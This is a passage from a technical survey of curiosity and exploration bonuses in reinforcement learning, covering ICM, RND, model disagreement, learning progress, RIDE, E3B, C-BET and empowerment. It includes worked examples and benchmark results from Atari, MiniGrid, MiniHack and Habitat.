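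Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, where the only reward was for finding a vest 270 steps away. The A3C algorithm never found the vest without a bonus but learned to find it reliably with ICM. From a start 350 steps away, ICM reached a perfect score in two of only three runs, while a variant that predicted pixels never succeeded. With 40% of the image replaced by white noise in the 270-step task, ICM still reached a perfect score, but the pixel variant did much worse than it had without the noise.

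The noise in this test did not depend on the agent's actions. If the agent has a remote control that puts a random picture on a screen, a new picture shows that it pressed the button. The inverse model can use the picture to infer that action, so training encourages the encoder to represent the screen, and the noise can affect the bonus again. The encoder can also leave out something important that the agent cannot immediately affect.

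Like the hash bonus, ICM is also limited because the agent must reach a new place before it can earn anything there. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent got stuck at a pit that takes a particular sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. It never crossed, so it received no signal that anything was on the other side.

### Random Network Distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, chose a prediction task whose answer contains no randomness. Random Network Distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). These numbers have no useful meaning. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers, and the bonus for a new observation is its squared error:

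bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

A network is usually more accurate on inputs that resemble its training data, so the error is small for familiar observations and large for new ones. Burda and colleagues tested this by training the predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible input, which would remove the bonus everywhere, but this did not happen with ordinary training in the test.

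A prediction can be wrong because the model has seen too few similar cases, because the outcome is random, because the model lacks information or capacity, or because training failed to find a good solution. An exploration bonus should reward the agent only for errors of the first kind. In RND, the observation fully determines the right answer, and the predictor can be large enough to represent it, which rules out randomness and lack of capacity as causes.

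RND requires careful scaling of both its inputs and its bonus. The target network cannot adapt to its inputs, so if the inputs vary too little, its outputs will too. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running average from each pixel, divide by its standard deviation and clip the result to the range from −5 to 5. They also divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns, because raw errors differ greatly between games and shrink during training.

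In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm, PPO, averaged 2,497 without a bonus, and an average human scores 4,753. Burda and colleagues knew of no earlier method that beat the human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found all 24 and scored 17,500. But most of these experiments used 1.97 billion frames, about twenty times as many as the pseudo-count agent had used when it reached 6,600 points. The RND agent also kept separate value estimates for the bonus and the game's rewards, so the bonus was not the only change from earlier work.

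Planning far ahead remained a problem. The first level has six locked doors and four keys, and each key works only once. The exit lies behind two of the doors, so the agent has to save two keys for them, leaving two easier doors closed and giving up the points for opening them. The bonus gave the agent too little incentive to save the keys, and it did so only rarely, by chance.

Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, found two further weaknesses. The bonus fades as the predictor improves, and it hardly reacts to small changes in the image. They trained the target network as well, so that similar states produced more distinct outputs. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they counted one point for every increase in the game score. Over 128 million steps, RND averaged 5.3 points and their best variant averaged 8.9. Their agents also completed the first level. In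 *Pitfall!*, however, neither RND nor any new variant earned a reward. Pecháč and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extreme rarity of rewards, and add that blinking and randomly moving creatures draw the agent towards noise.

### Why noise pays for ever

The noisy-TV problem is named after a thought experiment in which an agent that receives a bonus for prediction errors finds a television showing static. The agent can never predict the next picture, so it keeps receiving the bonus and keeps watching.

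For example, an agent can walk down a corridor to a picture that always has the value 1, or look at a display that shows the result of a fair coin toss as 0 or 1. For each place, the agent's model predicts the average of the values the agent has seen there, counting a starting guess of 0.5 as one observation. The bonus is the squared prediction error.

On the first visit to the corridor, the prediction is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.5² = 0.25. The model then averages 0.5 and 1, so its next prediction is 0.75 and the bonus falls to 0.0625. On visit n the bonus is 0.25/n². For the coin, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the bonus never settles below 0.25. The bonus is slightly higher early on because the first few tosses pull the prediction away from 0.5.

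| Visit | Bonus for the corridor | Average bonus for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.25 |
| Total for 100 visits | 0.41 | 25.9 |

An agent that maximises this bonus soon leaves the corridor and watches the coin for the rest of training. Lowering the weight β does not change this preference, because it shrinks both bonuses by the same factor.

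A model can also keep making errors when the outcome is not random. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) describes a robot arm that pushes a bunch of keys. Physics determines where each key ends up, but the motion is so complicated that the model keeps making errors, so the robot may keep pushing the keys. The same can happen when the agent cannot observe something that affects the outcome.

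In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of a television in a simulated maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal, which gave the only reward. Without a bonus, it never found the goal. With a bonus for prediction error, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television on a wall and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, both with ICM's learned features and with features from a fixed random network, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

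This study had found no such effect in ordinary games, but it appeared in the RND experiments on *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. An agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next state moved back and forth between two rooms. It could not know whether one more step near the boundary would take it across, so the error there never went away. The agent averaged 400 points, far below both RND and the agent without a bonus.

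RND resists some kinds of noise but not others. The coin display shows only two pictures, and the predictor soon learns the target's output for both, so the bonus disappears. A screen of static shows a new picture every time, so the predictor's error can stay high even though the target's output for each picture is fixed.

### Disagreement between several models

One remedy is to train several models and use their disagreement as the bonus. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta trained five, each with different starting weights and its own random sample of the agent's experience, and used the variance of their predictions as the bonus. In a new place, the predictions differ because none of the models has learned what happens there. At the coin display, the predictions all approach 0.5, so the bonus shrinks even though every prediction is still wrong. If each model predicts the average of its sample of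 the tosses, the variance after 100 tosses is about 0.0025, a hundredth of the error bonus.

Pathak and colleagues compared disagreement with prediction error on images of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to another 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough examples, disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases, while prediction error stayed higher for the random case. In the maze with the television, the disagreement bonus did better than prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

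This bonus does not depend on what happens next, so the agent can calculate it before acting and adjust the action directly to increase it. Pathak and colleagues used it on a real robot arm, which learned to touch objects in fewer than 1,000 attempts. When tested with objects it had not seen, the robot touched one in 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions. With a prediction-error bonus, the figure was 1%, but that robot also used a less efficient learning method, so the difference in bonuses alone does not explain the gap.

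The drawback is the computation needed to train and run several models at every step. The models must also differ enough to make different predictions in states that none of them has learned to predict. A substitute that needs less computation gets several predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it, but it did not perform as well in the noisy Atari games.

### Information gain

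An agent can also earn a bonus for how much an observation changes its beliefs about how the world works. This quantity is the information gain. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, show how it relates to surprisal, a measure of prediction error equal to −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the observed outcome. If the model updates its beliefs perfectly, then on average

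surprisal = information gain + randomness of the outcome

Suppose a closed door leads to either a red or a blue room, with equal odds. Opening it for the first time has a surprisal of 1 bit, all of it information gain, and opening it again has a surprisal of 0. Each toss of a coin the agent knows is fair also has a surprisal of 1 bit, but none of it is information gain. An agent rewarded for surprisal therefore keeps tossing the coin, while one rewarded for information gain opens the door once and then explores elsewhere.

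To compute information gain exactly, the agent must assign a probability to every possible model of its environment and update them all after each observation. VIME (variational information maximising exploration, 2016) approximates this with a neural network that keeps a probability distribution over its weights. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe such methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale to images. In the *Doom* maze with the vest 270 steps away, VIME averaged 46% of the maximum score and ICM averaged 100%. However, the two used different learning algorithms, and the VIME result came from another paper.

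### Learning progress without the noise

Schmidhuber's second idea, a bonus for improvement, needs less computation than information gain. But in the coin example, its simplest version rewards false improvement. Training on a toss moves the model's prediction slightly closer to that same toss, which counts as an improvement even though the model is no better at predicting the next one. Over 100 visits, the bonus totals about 2.1 for the coin and only 0.25 for the corridor. If the agent measures the error on new tosses instead, the total for the coin is about zero, while the total for the corridor is still 0.25.

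Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method of Hou and colleagues, works with errors on new observations. The agent has a model that predicts the next observation and records the logarithm of its error before training on that observation. A second network, the error model, learns from these records how large an error to expect for each observation and action. At every update, the error model trains on the errors of the previous version of the prediction model. The bonus is then

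expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version

At the coin display, the current version of the model predicts about as well as the previous one, so the bonus is close to zero on average. In the corridor, the current version predicts better, so the agent earns a bonus until the model stops improving.

Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this bonus is at least a constant multiple of the information gain and is zero when the gain is zero. They call it a monotone indicator of information gain, but a lower bound does not rule out a large bonus where the agent learns little.

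In their version of the handwritten-digit test, the LPM bonus reached zero for both the predictable and the random cases after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for a rival method that subtracts an estimate of the noise. They also tested exploration in Mountain Car, a simple driving task, with and without an extra control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of the state space that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

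| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | 91% | 13% |
| Disagreement | 91% | 61% |
| RND | 46% | 28% |
| LPM | 77% | 67% |

ICM lost the most, as expected when the agent can switch on the noise itself. LPM lost the least, but it explored less than ICM and the disagreement method when there was no noise. LPM's lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because its results varied widely between runs. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began earning a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million.

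Curiosity-Critic, the method of Bhaskara and Wang, estimates how much error will remain once the model has finished learning. It starts from the idea of rewarding each update for the total drop in error on all steps the agent has taken so far. Computing this directly would mean testing the model on its whole history every time. But suppose the error on one step is 0.8 at first and later falls to 0.5, 0.3 and finally 0.2. The drops add up to 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is just the first error minus the last. The agent therefore needs only the current error and an estimate of the final one:

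bonus = current error − estimated final error

A second network, the critic, makes the estimate. It trains on the error that remains right after each model update. For the coin, the critic's estimate approaches the error of the best possible prediction, and the bonus approaches zero.

Bhaskara and Wang tested this in a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started on the random side, next to the border. The table gives the model's average error on the predictable half after 35,000 steps.

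| Bonus | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the pixel pattern | 6.84 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND on the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 |

The simple improvement bonus did worse than random movement. This fits the flaw in the coin example, although Bhaskara and Wang attribute it to the high variance of the bonus's estimates. The critic estimated the error on the random cells to within 5% after 400 steps, long before the model had learned the predictable cells. RND did well when given the cell's position and badly when given the pattern, so the choice of input mattered more than the choice between RND and a visit count.

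The test suits Curiosity-Critic because the goal was to learn an accurate model and half the grid was pure noise. The test did not include disagreement or ICM. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried Curiosity-Critic on images or in standard games.

### Curiosity from a model that learns in context

Learning-progress bonuses normally require training a model repeatedly while the agent explores. A large sequence model can instead learn in context, so its predictions improve as it reads more of the agent's history, without any change to its weights. Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a policy could learn to explore from such a model's predictions alone. They first trained the model on random behaviour in many related environments, then froze it.

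Their main bonus compares two predictions of everything the agent observes later, one made with the current observation in the model's context and one with it masked. If the first prediction is better, the observation was useful.

They prove that no bonus built from a finite number of the model's predicted probabilities gives the right information gain in every MDP. This is partly because an observation can help the agent predict the next one without teaching it anything about how the world works. For example, an agent that already knows a whole building can still predict its next view better after seeing that it is in a doorway. This problem disappears when trials are independent, as in many scientific experiments, and the bonus then approaches the information gain as the number of trials grows.

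Elmoznino and colleagues confirmed this in three tasks with independent trials. In one, the agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and the measurements were noisy in some squares of a checkerboard. Among 1,000 random series of measurements, the top 10% by surprisal clustered in the noisy squares, while the top 10% by the new bonus avoided them. Policies trained on the new bonus did as well as those trained directly on the accuracy of the final estimate. In the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, surprisal also worked well at first. When the researchers added a colour that made the feedback unreliable, surprisal did worse than random guessing, but the new bonus still worked.

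The method needs many similar environments for training the model in advance. The model may also become less accurate when a curious policy produces histories unlike the random ones it learned from.

### Choosing a bonus and spotting an agent caught by noise

RND is a sensible first choice for image-based tasks with little randomness, because it is simple and adds little computation. ICM suits scenes with a lot of irrelevant movement that the agent cannot influence. If the agent's own actions can trigger random results, disagreement between models has the broadest evidence, including a test on a real robot, and is worth the extra computation if the models are small. LPM needs less computation and performed well under noise, but its results in Mountain Car suggest that it explores somewhat less when there is no noise. Curiosity-Critic is promising when the aim is an accurate model, though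 it has so far been tested only in a small grid.

How well a bonus works also depends on its input. For bonuses based on predicting the next state, the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues found that raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Features from a fixed random network did almost as well as ICM's features in Atari games, but ICM's features carried over better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.* If the designer knows which part of the observation is noise, removing it may help more than changing the bonus, as the two versions of RND in the grid show.

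An agent drawn to random noise keeps earning a high bonus in a place it has visited many times. A designer can check for this by plotting the average bonus for each region against the number of visits. In the coin example, the bonus for the corridor falls by a factor of 100 between the first and the tenth visit, while the bonus for the coin hardly changes. If the task runs in a simulator, the designer can also restore a saved state and repeat one action a hundred times. If the outcomes vary, the transition is probably random. If the outcome is always the same, the model probably lacks the capacity or the information to predict it, and a larger model or a longer history of observations may help.

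Repetitive behaviour alone is weaker evidence that a bonus has failed. After the RND agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected all the rewards it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest it did so because dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience. If so, the bonus was rewarding novelty as intended.

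## Bonuses for actions that change the environment

Opening a door usually helps an agent more than turning on the spot, but a bonus for rare or surprising states may reward the two almost equally. Some bonuses instead reward the agent for changing its surroundings, or for reaching places where it could change them. Researchers have tested these bonuses mainly in levels that a program generates anew for every episode, where it also matters whether a bonus measures novelty within the current episode or over all of training.

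### Why reward change rather than surprise

A bonus for prediction error disappears once the model has learned what an action does, even if the action is still useful. An agent that has opened a thousand doors can predict what an open door looks like, but it still has to open doors to move through the next maze. Visit counts have a different problem, which also occurs with raw images. In a newly generated maze, a new layout or wall colour can make almost every state look new.

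Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, proposed a bonus for the size of the change that an action causes, which need not shrink as the agent learns. RIDE stands for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration. It uses the same kind of encoder φ as ICM, but where ICM compares the features after an action with a prediction of them, RIDE compares them with the features before the action:

bonus = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N_ep(s′)

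Here N_ep(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited the new state s′ in the current episode, including this visit. The encoder does not learn from the bonus. If it did, the agent could increase its bonus by moving the features further apart without changing anything in the environment.

### Why RIDE divides by the visit count

Suppose an agent stands at a closed door. Opening or closing the door changes the features by a distance of 1, and a step into a new cell changes them by 0.4. The table shows the bonus the agent receives if it keeps opening and closing the door.

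| Move | Door afterwards | Visits to that state | Bonus without division | RIDE bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | closed | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | open | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | closed | 3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 12 | closed | 7 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Total for 100 moves | | | 100 | 24.6 |

If the agent instead opens the door once and then walks through 99 new cells, it earns 1 + 99 × 0.4 = 40.6 with or without the division. Without the division, staying at the door therefore earns more than twice as much as exploring. With the division, exploring earns more, and from the twelfth move on, opening or closing the door again earns less than stepping into a new cell.

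Raileanu and Rocktäschel observed this behaviour in mazes of twelve rooms. Without the division, the trained agent went back and forth between two states and visited at most ten different states per episode. With the division, it eventually visited about 100. An agent that received only a count bonus solved none of the tasks in this comparison, so the episodic count was not enough by itself.

### Results in MiniGrid

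The main test was MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, doors, keys and balls. The agent sees only part of the grid and has seven actions, such as turning, moving forward and picking up an object. It earns a reward only when it completes the task. Raileanu and Rocktäschel compared RIDE with a lifetime visit count, RND and ICM, using the same learning algorithm (IMPALA) and five runs for each. RIDE needed the fewest frames in every task. It also solved some tasks in which the other agents had earned no reward after more than 100 million frames.

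The bonuses favour different actions. The next table gives the average bonus per action in a maze of seven rooms, after training on a task that all three methods can solve.

| Bonus | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
| ICM | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |
| RND | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |

RIDE gave about seven times as much for opening a door as for turning, while ICM and RND hardly distinguished between the two.

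Raileanu and Rocktäschel also trained agents on the bonus alone, with no reward for reaching the goal, for 50 million frames in ten-room mazes to see how far each would get.

| Bonus | Furthest room, same maze every episode | Furthest room, new maze every episode |
|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 10 | 10 |
| Lifetime count | 9 | 4 |
| RND | 9 | 3 |
| ICM | 6 | 2 |

The older bonuses worked fairly well in a fixed maze but poorly when the maze kept changing.

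Later tests suggest much of RIDE's advantage came from dividing by episodic visits. Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same division to the other bonuses. They trained every agent with PPO and ran each setting three times. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to find a key and fetch a ball from behind a locked door. In ObstructedMaze, the keys are inside boxes and balls block the doors. The table shows how many millions of steps each agent needed to reach the best possible average return.

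| Bonus | KeyCorridor, undivided | KeyCorridor, divided | ObstructedMaze, undivided | ObstructedMaze, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 11.4 | 6.6 | 39.7 | 30.9 |
| ICM | 8.0 | 5.3 | 34.0 | 19.1 |
| RND | 10.8 | 4.3 | over 50 | 18.5 |
| Lifetime count | over 30 | 4.0 | over 50 | 33.2 |

RIDE was not the fastest in either task. Three runs are too few to rank bonuses with similar results, but the division sped up learning with all four.

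### Episodic novelty

A state has episodic novelty if the agent has rarely or never visited it in the current episode. This matters when levels change between episodes. Suppose the goal is in the top left corner of a new map, and the agent has visited that corner a thousand times in earlier maps. A lifetime bonus of 1/√N, where N counts all visits to that position, is then only about 0.03, even though the agent has never seen what is in this map's corner. An episodic count restarts from zero, so the agent gets the full bonus of 1 for going there.

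In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022) removed this count from RIDE and two other methods, AGAC and NovelD, and all three then failed to learn in MiniGrid. NovelD rewards an agent for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one, as measured by RND, but only on its first visit to the new state in that episode.

Like lifetime counts, episodic counts fail when no state repeats exactly. Henaff and colleagues found an example in MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game *NetHack*. Its observations include a clock, so every state is new, and the standard version of NovelD performed poorly. Counting only the agent's position worked well in navigation tasks but failed in tasks that required skills such as using objects, while counting only the game's text messages had the opposite results.

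### E3B

Henaff and colleagues therefore replaced the count with a measure that also works for states that are merely similar. Their method, E3B (Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses), gives the agent the bonus

bonus = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ) φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

The sum is over the earlier states sᵢ of the episode. The encoder φ is trained as in ICM, I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ ensures that C has an inverse. C records which combinations of features the agent has already encountered, and it is reset at the start of every episode.

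For example, suppose there are two features, λ = 0.1, and the agent has visited a state with features (1, 0) four times and a state with features (0, 1) once. C then has 4.1 and 1.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another visit to the first state gives a bonus of 1/4.1, or 0.24, and another visit to the second gives 1/1.1, or 0.91. When each state has its own feature, as here, the bonus is close to 1/N_ep, where N_ep is the number of earlier visits. A visit to a state with features (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.36/4.1 + 0.64/1.1 = 0.67. The agent has never visited this state, but its bonus depends on how much it resembles the other two.

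Over 16 MiniHack tasks with five runs each, E3B did better overall than RND, ICM, RIDE and every version of NovelD. E3B received the full observation, including the clock. A version that never reset C and another with random features both did significantly worse. Henaff and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone in Habitat, a simulator with realistic images of building interiors. E3B agents revealed more of the map in buildings new to them than agents with ICM, RND or NovelD.

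An agent can sometimes explore a level more efficiently than by visiting as many different states as possible. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) describes a bonus that also credits the agent for states it has not visited but can predict. The agent can then earn a bonus for reaching a place that gives access to many new states, without entering each one.

### Lifetime or episodic novelty?

In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) varied the number of maps to find out when each kind of novelty works. In their MiniHack task, the agent had to cross several rooms to reach a goal, and touching the lava walls ended the episode. The lifetime bonus was 1/√N for the agent's position. The episodic bonus was 1 on the first visit to a position in the episode and 0 afterwards. The table gives the average reward over five runs.

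| Number of different maps | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The episodic bonus can fail when the map stays the same between episodes. Suppose there are ten corridors, each so long that walking to its end takes a whole episode, and only one leads to a reward. The agent earns the same episodic bonus in every corridor, so it has no reason to try a different one next time. If it settles on one at random, its chance of choosing the right one is 1 in 10. A lifetime bonus shrinks in corridors the agent has already explored, so the agent tries the others. In a fixed MiniHack map of rooms and corridors, agents with the lifetime bonus averaged 0.96, while those with the episodic bonus averaged 0.10.

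Henaff and colleagues explain both results by whether the counted feature is equally valuable in every level. A position's value changes between levels because the goal moves, but the message "The door opens!" indicates progress in any map. When they counted messages instead of positions, the lifetime bonus averaged 0.99 even with a new map in every episode, while the episodic bonus averaged 0.59. The choice of bonus therefore depends on both the feature and the levels.

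A designer who does not know how much the levels have in common can multiply the episodic bonus by the lifetime bonus. The product averaged 0.83 in the rooms with new maps, using positions, and 0.91 in the corridors. In the 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B's episodic bonus by the RND or NovelD bonus improved meaningfully on E3B alone, but adding a lifetime bonus to it did not. This is probably because the lifetime bonus shrinks during training and the episodic one does not, so the episodic bonus eventually makes up most of the sum. The Atari agent Never Give Up also combines episodic and lifetime novelty.

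Image-based tests showed a similar pattern. RND did well and E3B poorly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the game is the same in every episode, while E3B did well and RND poorly in Habitat. The product nearly matched RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Habitat it did better than the lifetime bonuses but worse than E3B.

### C-BET and rare changes

The size of a change depends on how the agent represents its observations. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, use the example of a grid in which the number 10 marks the agent and the number 5 marks a key. If the bonus is the distance between these raw numbers before and after an action, moving around earns more than picking up the key. Their method, C-BET (Change-Based Exploration Transfer), rewards rare changes instead of large ones:

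bonus = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c))

N(s′) is the count for the new state, and N(c) is the count for the change c, which is the difference between the agent's view in all directions before and after the action. Suppose a step forward leads to a state with a count of 20 and causes a change with a count of 980. The bonus is 1/(20 + 980), or 0.001. If picking up a key leads to a state with a count of 5 and causes a change with a count of 5, the bonus is 1/(5 + 5), or 0.1. Bumping into a wall earns a very small bonus because "no change" is a very common result.

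C-BET first trains an exploration policy on the bonus alone, in one or more environments, and then uses that policy in new ones. If the counts kept growing during this first stage, the bonus would eventually fall to almost zero and every policy would look equally good, so the agent has to reset its counts from time to time.

If visit counts were reset at the start of every episode, the agent could learn never to visit some states. Suppose it starts in A and can go to B or D. From B it can only go to C and back, and from D it cannot leave. With a plain bonus of 1/N for the Nth visit to a state, six moves between B and C earn 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 3.67, while six moves in D earn 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45. These totals are the same in every episode, so the best policy never visits D. C-BET therefore resets the counts at random steps, with a probability of at most 1 − γ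 per step. With γ = 0.99, this is at most once every 100 steps on average, so the agent often starts an episode with earlier visits to B and C still counted and their bonuses already reduced.

In a new environment, the exploration policy gives each action a fixed score. The agent adds this to a second score that it learns from the environment reward, and chooses its actions based on the sum. At first, the fixed scores guide it towards keys and doors. As it finds rewards, the learned scores gradually come to dominate the sum.

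Parisi and colleagues trained exploration policies in three MiniGrid environments and transferred them to ten environments, seven of which were new. Before any training on the environment reward, the C-BET policy reached the goal some of the time in all ten. A policy trained on lifetime counts succeeded mostly in familiar environments, and those trained with RIDE, RND or prediction error did little better than random actions. After further training, only C-BET solved the hardest version of ObstructedMaze, but no method learned to solve a maze of twelve rooms. In Habitat, a C-BET policy trained in one apartment visited more than twice as many states in new scenes as any other method.

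### Empowerment

RIDE and C-BET reward changes that the agent has made. Empowerment measures how much the agent could control what it observes next, whether or not it uses that control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, define it as the largest amount of information that the agent's actions A can carry about a later observation S′:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

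H(S′) is the uncertainty about the observation, in bits, before the action is known. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to actions, or to sequences of actions if the agent looks several steps ahead.

Suppose an agent sees a lamp and has two buttons, one that turns the lamp on and one that turns it off. If the agent presses each with probability 1/2, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. Knowing which button the agent pressed removes all of it, so the actions carry 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information about the lamp. If the agent pressed one button 90% of the time, the lamp would be easier to guess and the information would fall to 0.47 bits. Equal probabilities give the maximum, so the empowerment is 1 bit.

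| Effect of the two buttons | Uncertainty about the lamp | Uncertainty once the button is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turns it on, the other off | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The same, but with the opposite result 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Both turn it on | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Both give a random result | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Random noise, like that of the lamp in the last row, does not attract an agent that maximises empowerment, because the agent cannot control it.

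In a world without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about (restated in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, 2026). On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or move in four directions can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues added a box to this grid. A fixed box blocked some routes and lowered the empowerment of nearby cells to as little as 5.86 bits. A box the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because different positions of the box count as different outcomes. The increase disappeared when the agent could not perceive the box.

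An agent that receives each state's empowerment as a bonus therefore moves towards places where it has many options. It also has a reason to avoid traps. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of a state that the agent can never leave, where all actions have the same outcome and empowerment is zero.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation needed to calculate empowerment. An agent that can choose from five actions at each step already has about 9.8 million possible action sequences over ten steps. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls the exact quantity "notoriously expensive to compute", and designers usually approximate it.

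### How these bonuses fail

A bonus for change can reward harmful changes as well as useful ones. Breaking a vase may change the features as much as opening a door, and it may happen less often. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested RIDE in a task with moving obstacles, where a collision carried a 1-point penalty and ended the episode. The agent learned to avoid the obstacles even though chasing them could earn large bonuses, but it observed the penalty every time it hit an obstacle. A household robot that spills water while nobody is watching can earn a bonus for the change without observing any penalty.

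Parisi and colleagues also warn that an exploration policy may lead an agent to dangerous states or harmful objects. They suggest reducing the policy's weight over time if exploration conflicts with the task, but this does not prevent harm at the start.

The bonus can distract the agent in tasks that require little change. A robot that has to hold a tray level succeeds by preventing change, but it earns a bonus for tilting the tray. The problem is milder in MiniGrid, where an agent crossing a series of rooms only has to move and open doors, so three of its seven actions are useless. When Andres and colleagues gave bonuses only for the first visit to a state in each episode, RIDE needed 3.2 million steps to master mazes of seven small rooms, while ICM needed 1.6 million. The researchers suggest that RIDE keeps the agent trying all its actions for longer. The evidence is limited, because RIDE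 was faster than ICM in the same mazes when both bonuses were divided by the square root of the visit count.

Control can also be worthless to the agent. In the companion paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv describe an agent that lives in darkness but can produce a flash of light and see it. The flash adds to the agent's empowerment whether or not it is useful. Viteri and colleagues show that maximising empowerment can lead an agent to learn less. In their example of the machine with an alarm, empowerment is 1 bit when the agent can control a digit on the display and zero when the display is off. Every policy that maximises average empowerment therefore keeps the display on and skips the inspection.

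Another risk is that episodic bonuses reset every episode, so an agent that has already learned the task can still earn them by taking detours. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that neither E3B nor NovelD guarantees that adding the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. A designer can look for such problems by recording the bonus for each type of action and the number of different states visited per episode. A high total bonus from only a few states suggests a loop like the one at the door. If the total bonus is high across many states but the task return is falling, the agent is probably exploring at the expense of the task.

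## Weighing the bonus against the task reward

An agent with any of these bonuses maximises the environment reward plus β times the bonus. If the weight β is too small, the agent explores little better than it would without the bonus. If β is too large, the agent may keep collecting bonuses instead of finishing the task, even after it has found the goal. Designers can scale the bonus, lower its weight during training, estimate the values of the two rewards separately, or train several policies with different weights. They can also change the form of the bonus so that, under certain assumptions, the best policy for the task stays the same.

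### When a loop is worth more than the goal

Suppose an agent stands next to a goal. Entering it gives an environment reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can instead walk around a loop that pays a weighted bonus of 0.02 per step. With γ = 0.99, walking around the loop forever is worth

0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2

This is twice the value of the goal, so the agent never enters the goal state, although it has learned where that state is and what it is worth.

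The break-even point is a bonus of 0.01 per step. Each extra step in the loop delays the goal by one step and lowers its value by 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so any larger bonus makes it worthwhile to stay in the loop. For a goal worth R, the threshold is (1 − γ)R. With R = 1 and γ = 0.999, it is only 0.001, so even a small bonus can distract an agent that gives a lot of weight to future rewards.

If the bonus shrinks with visits, the preference eventually reverses.

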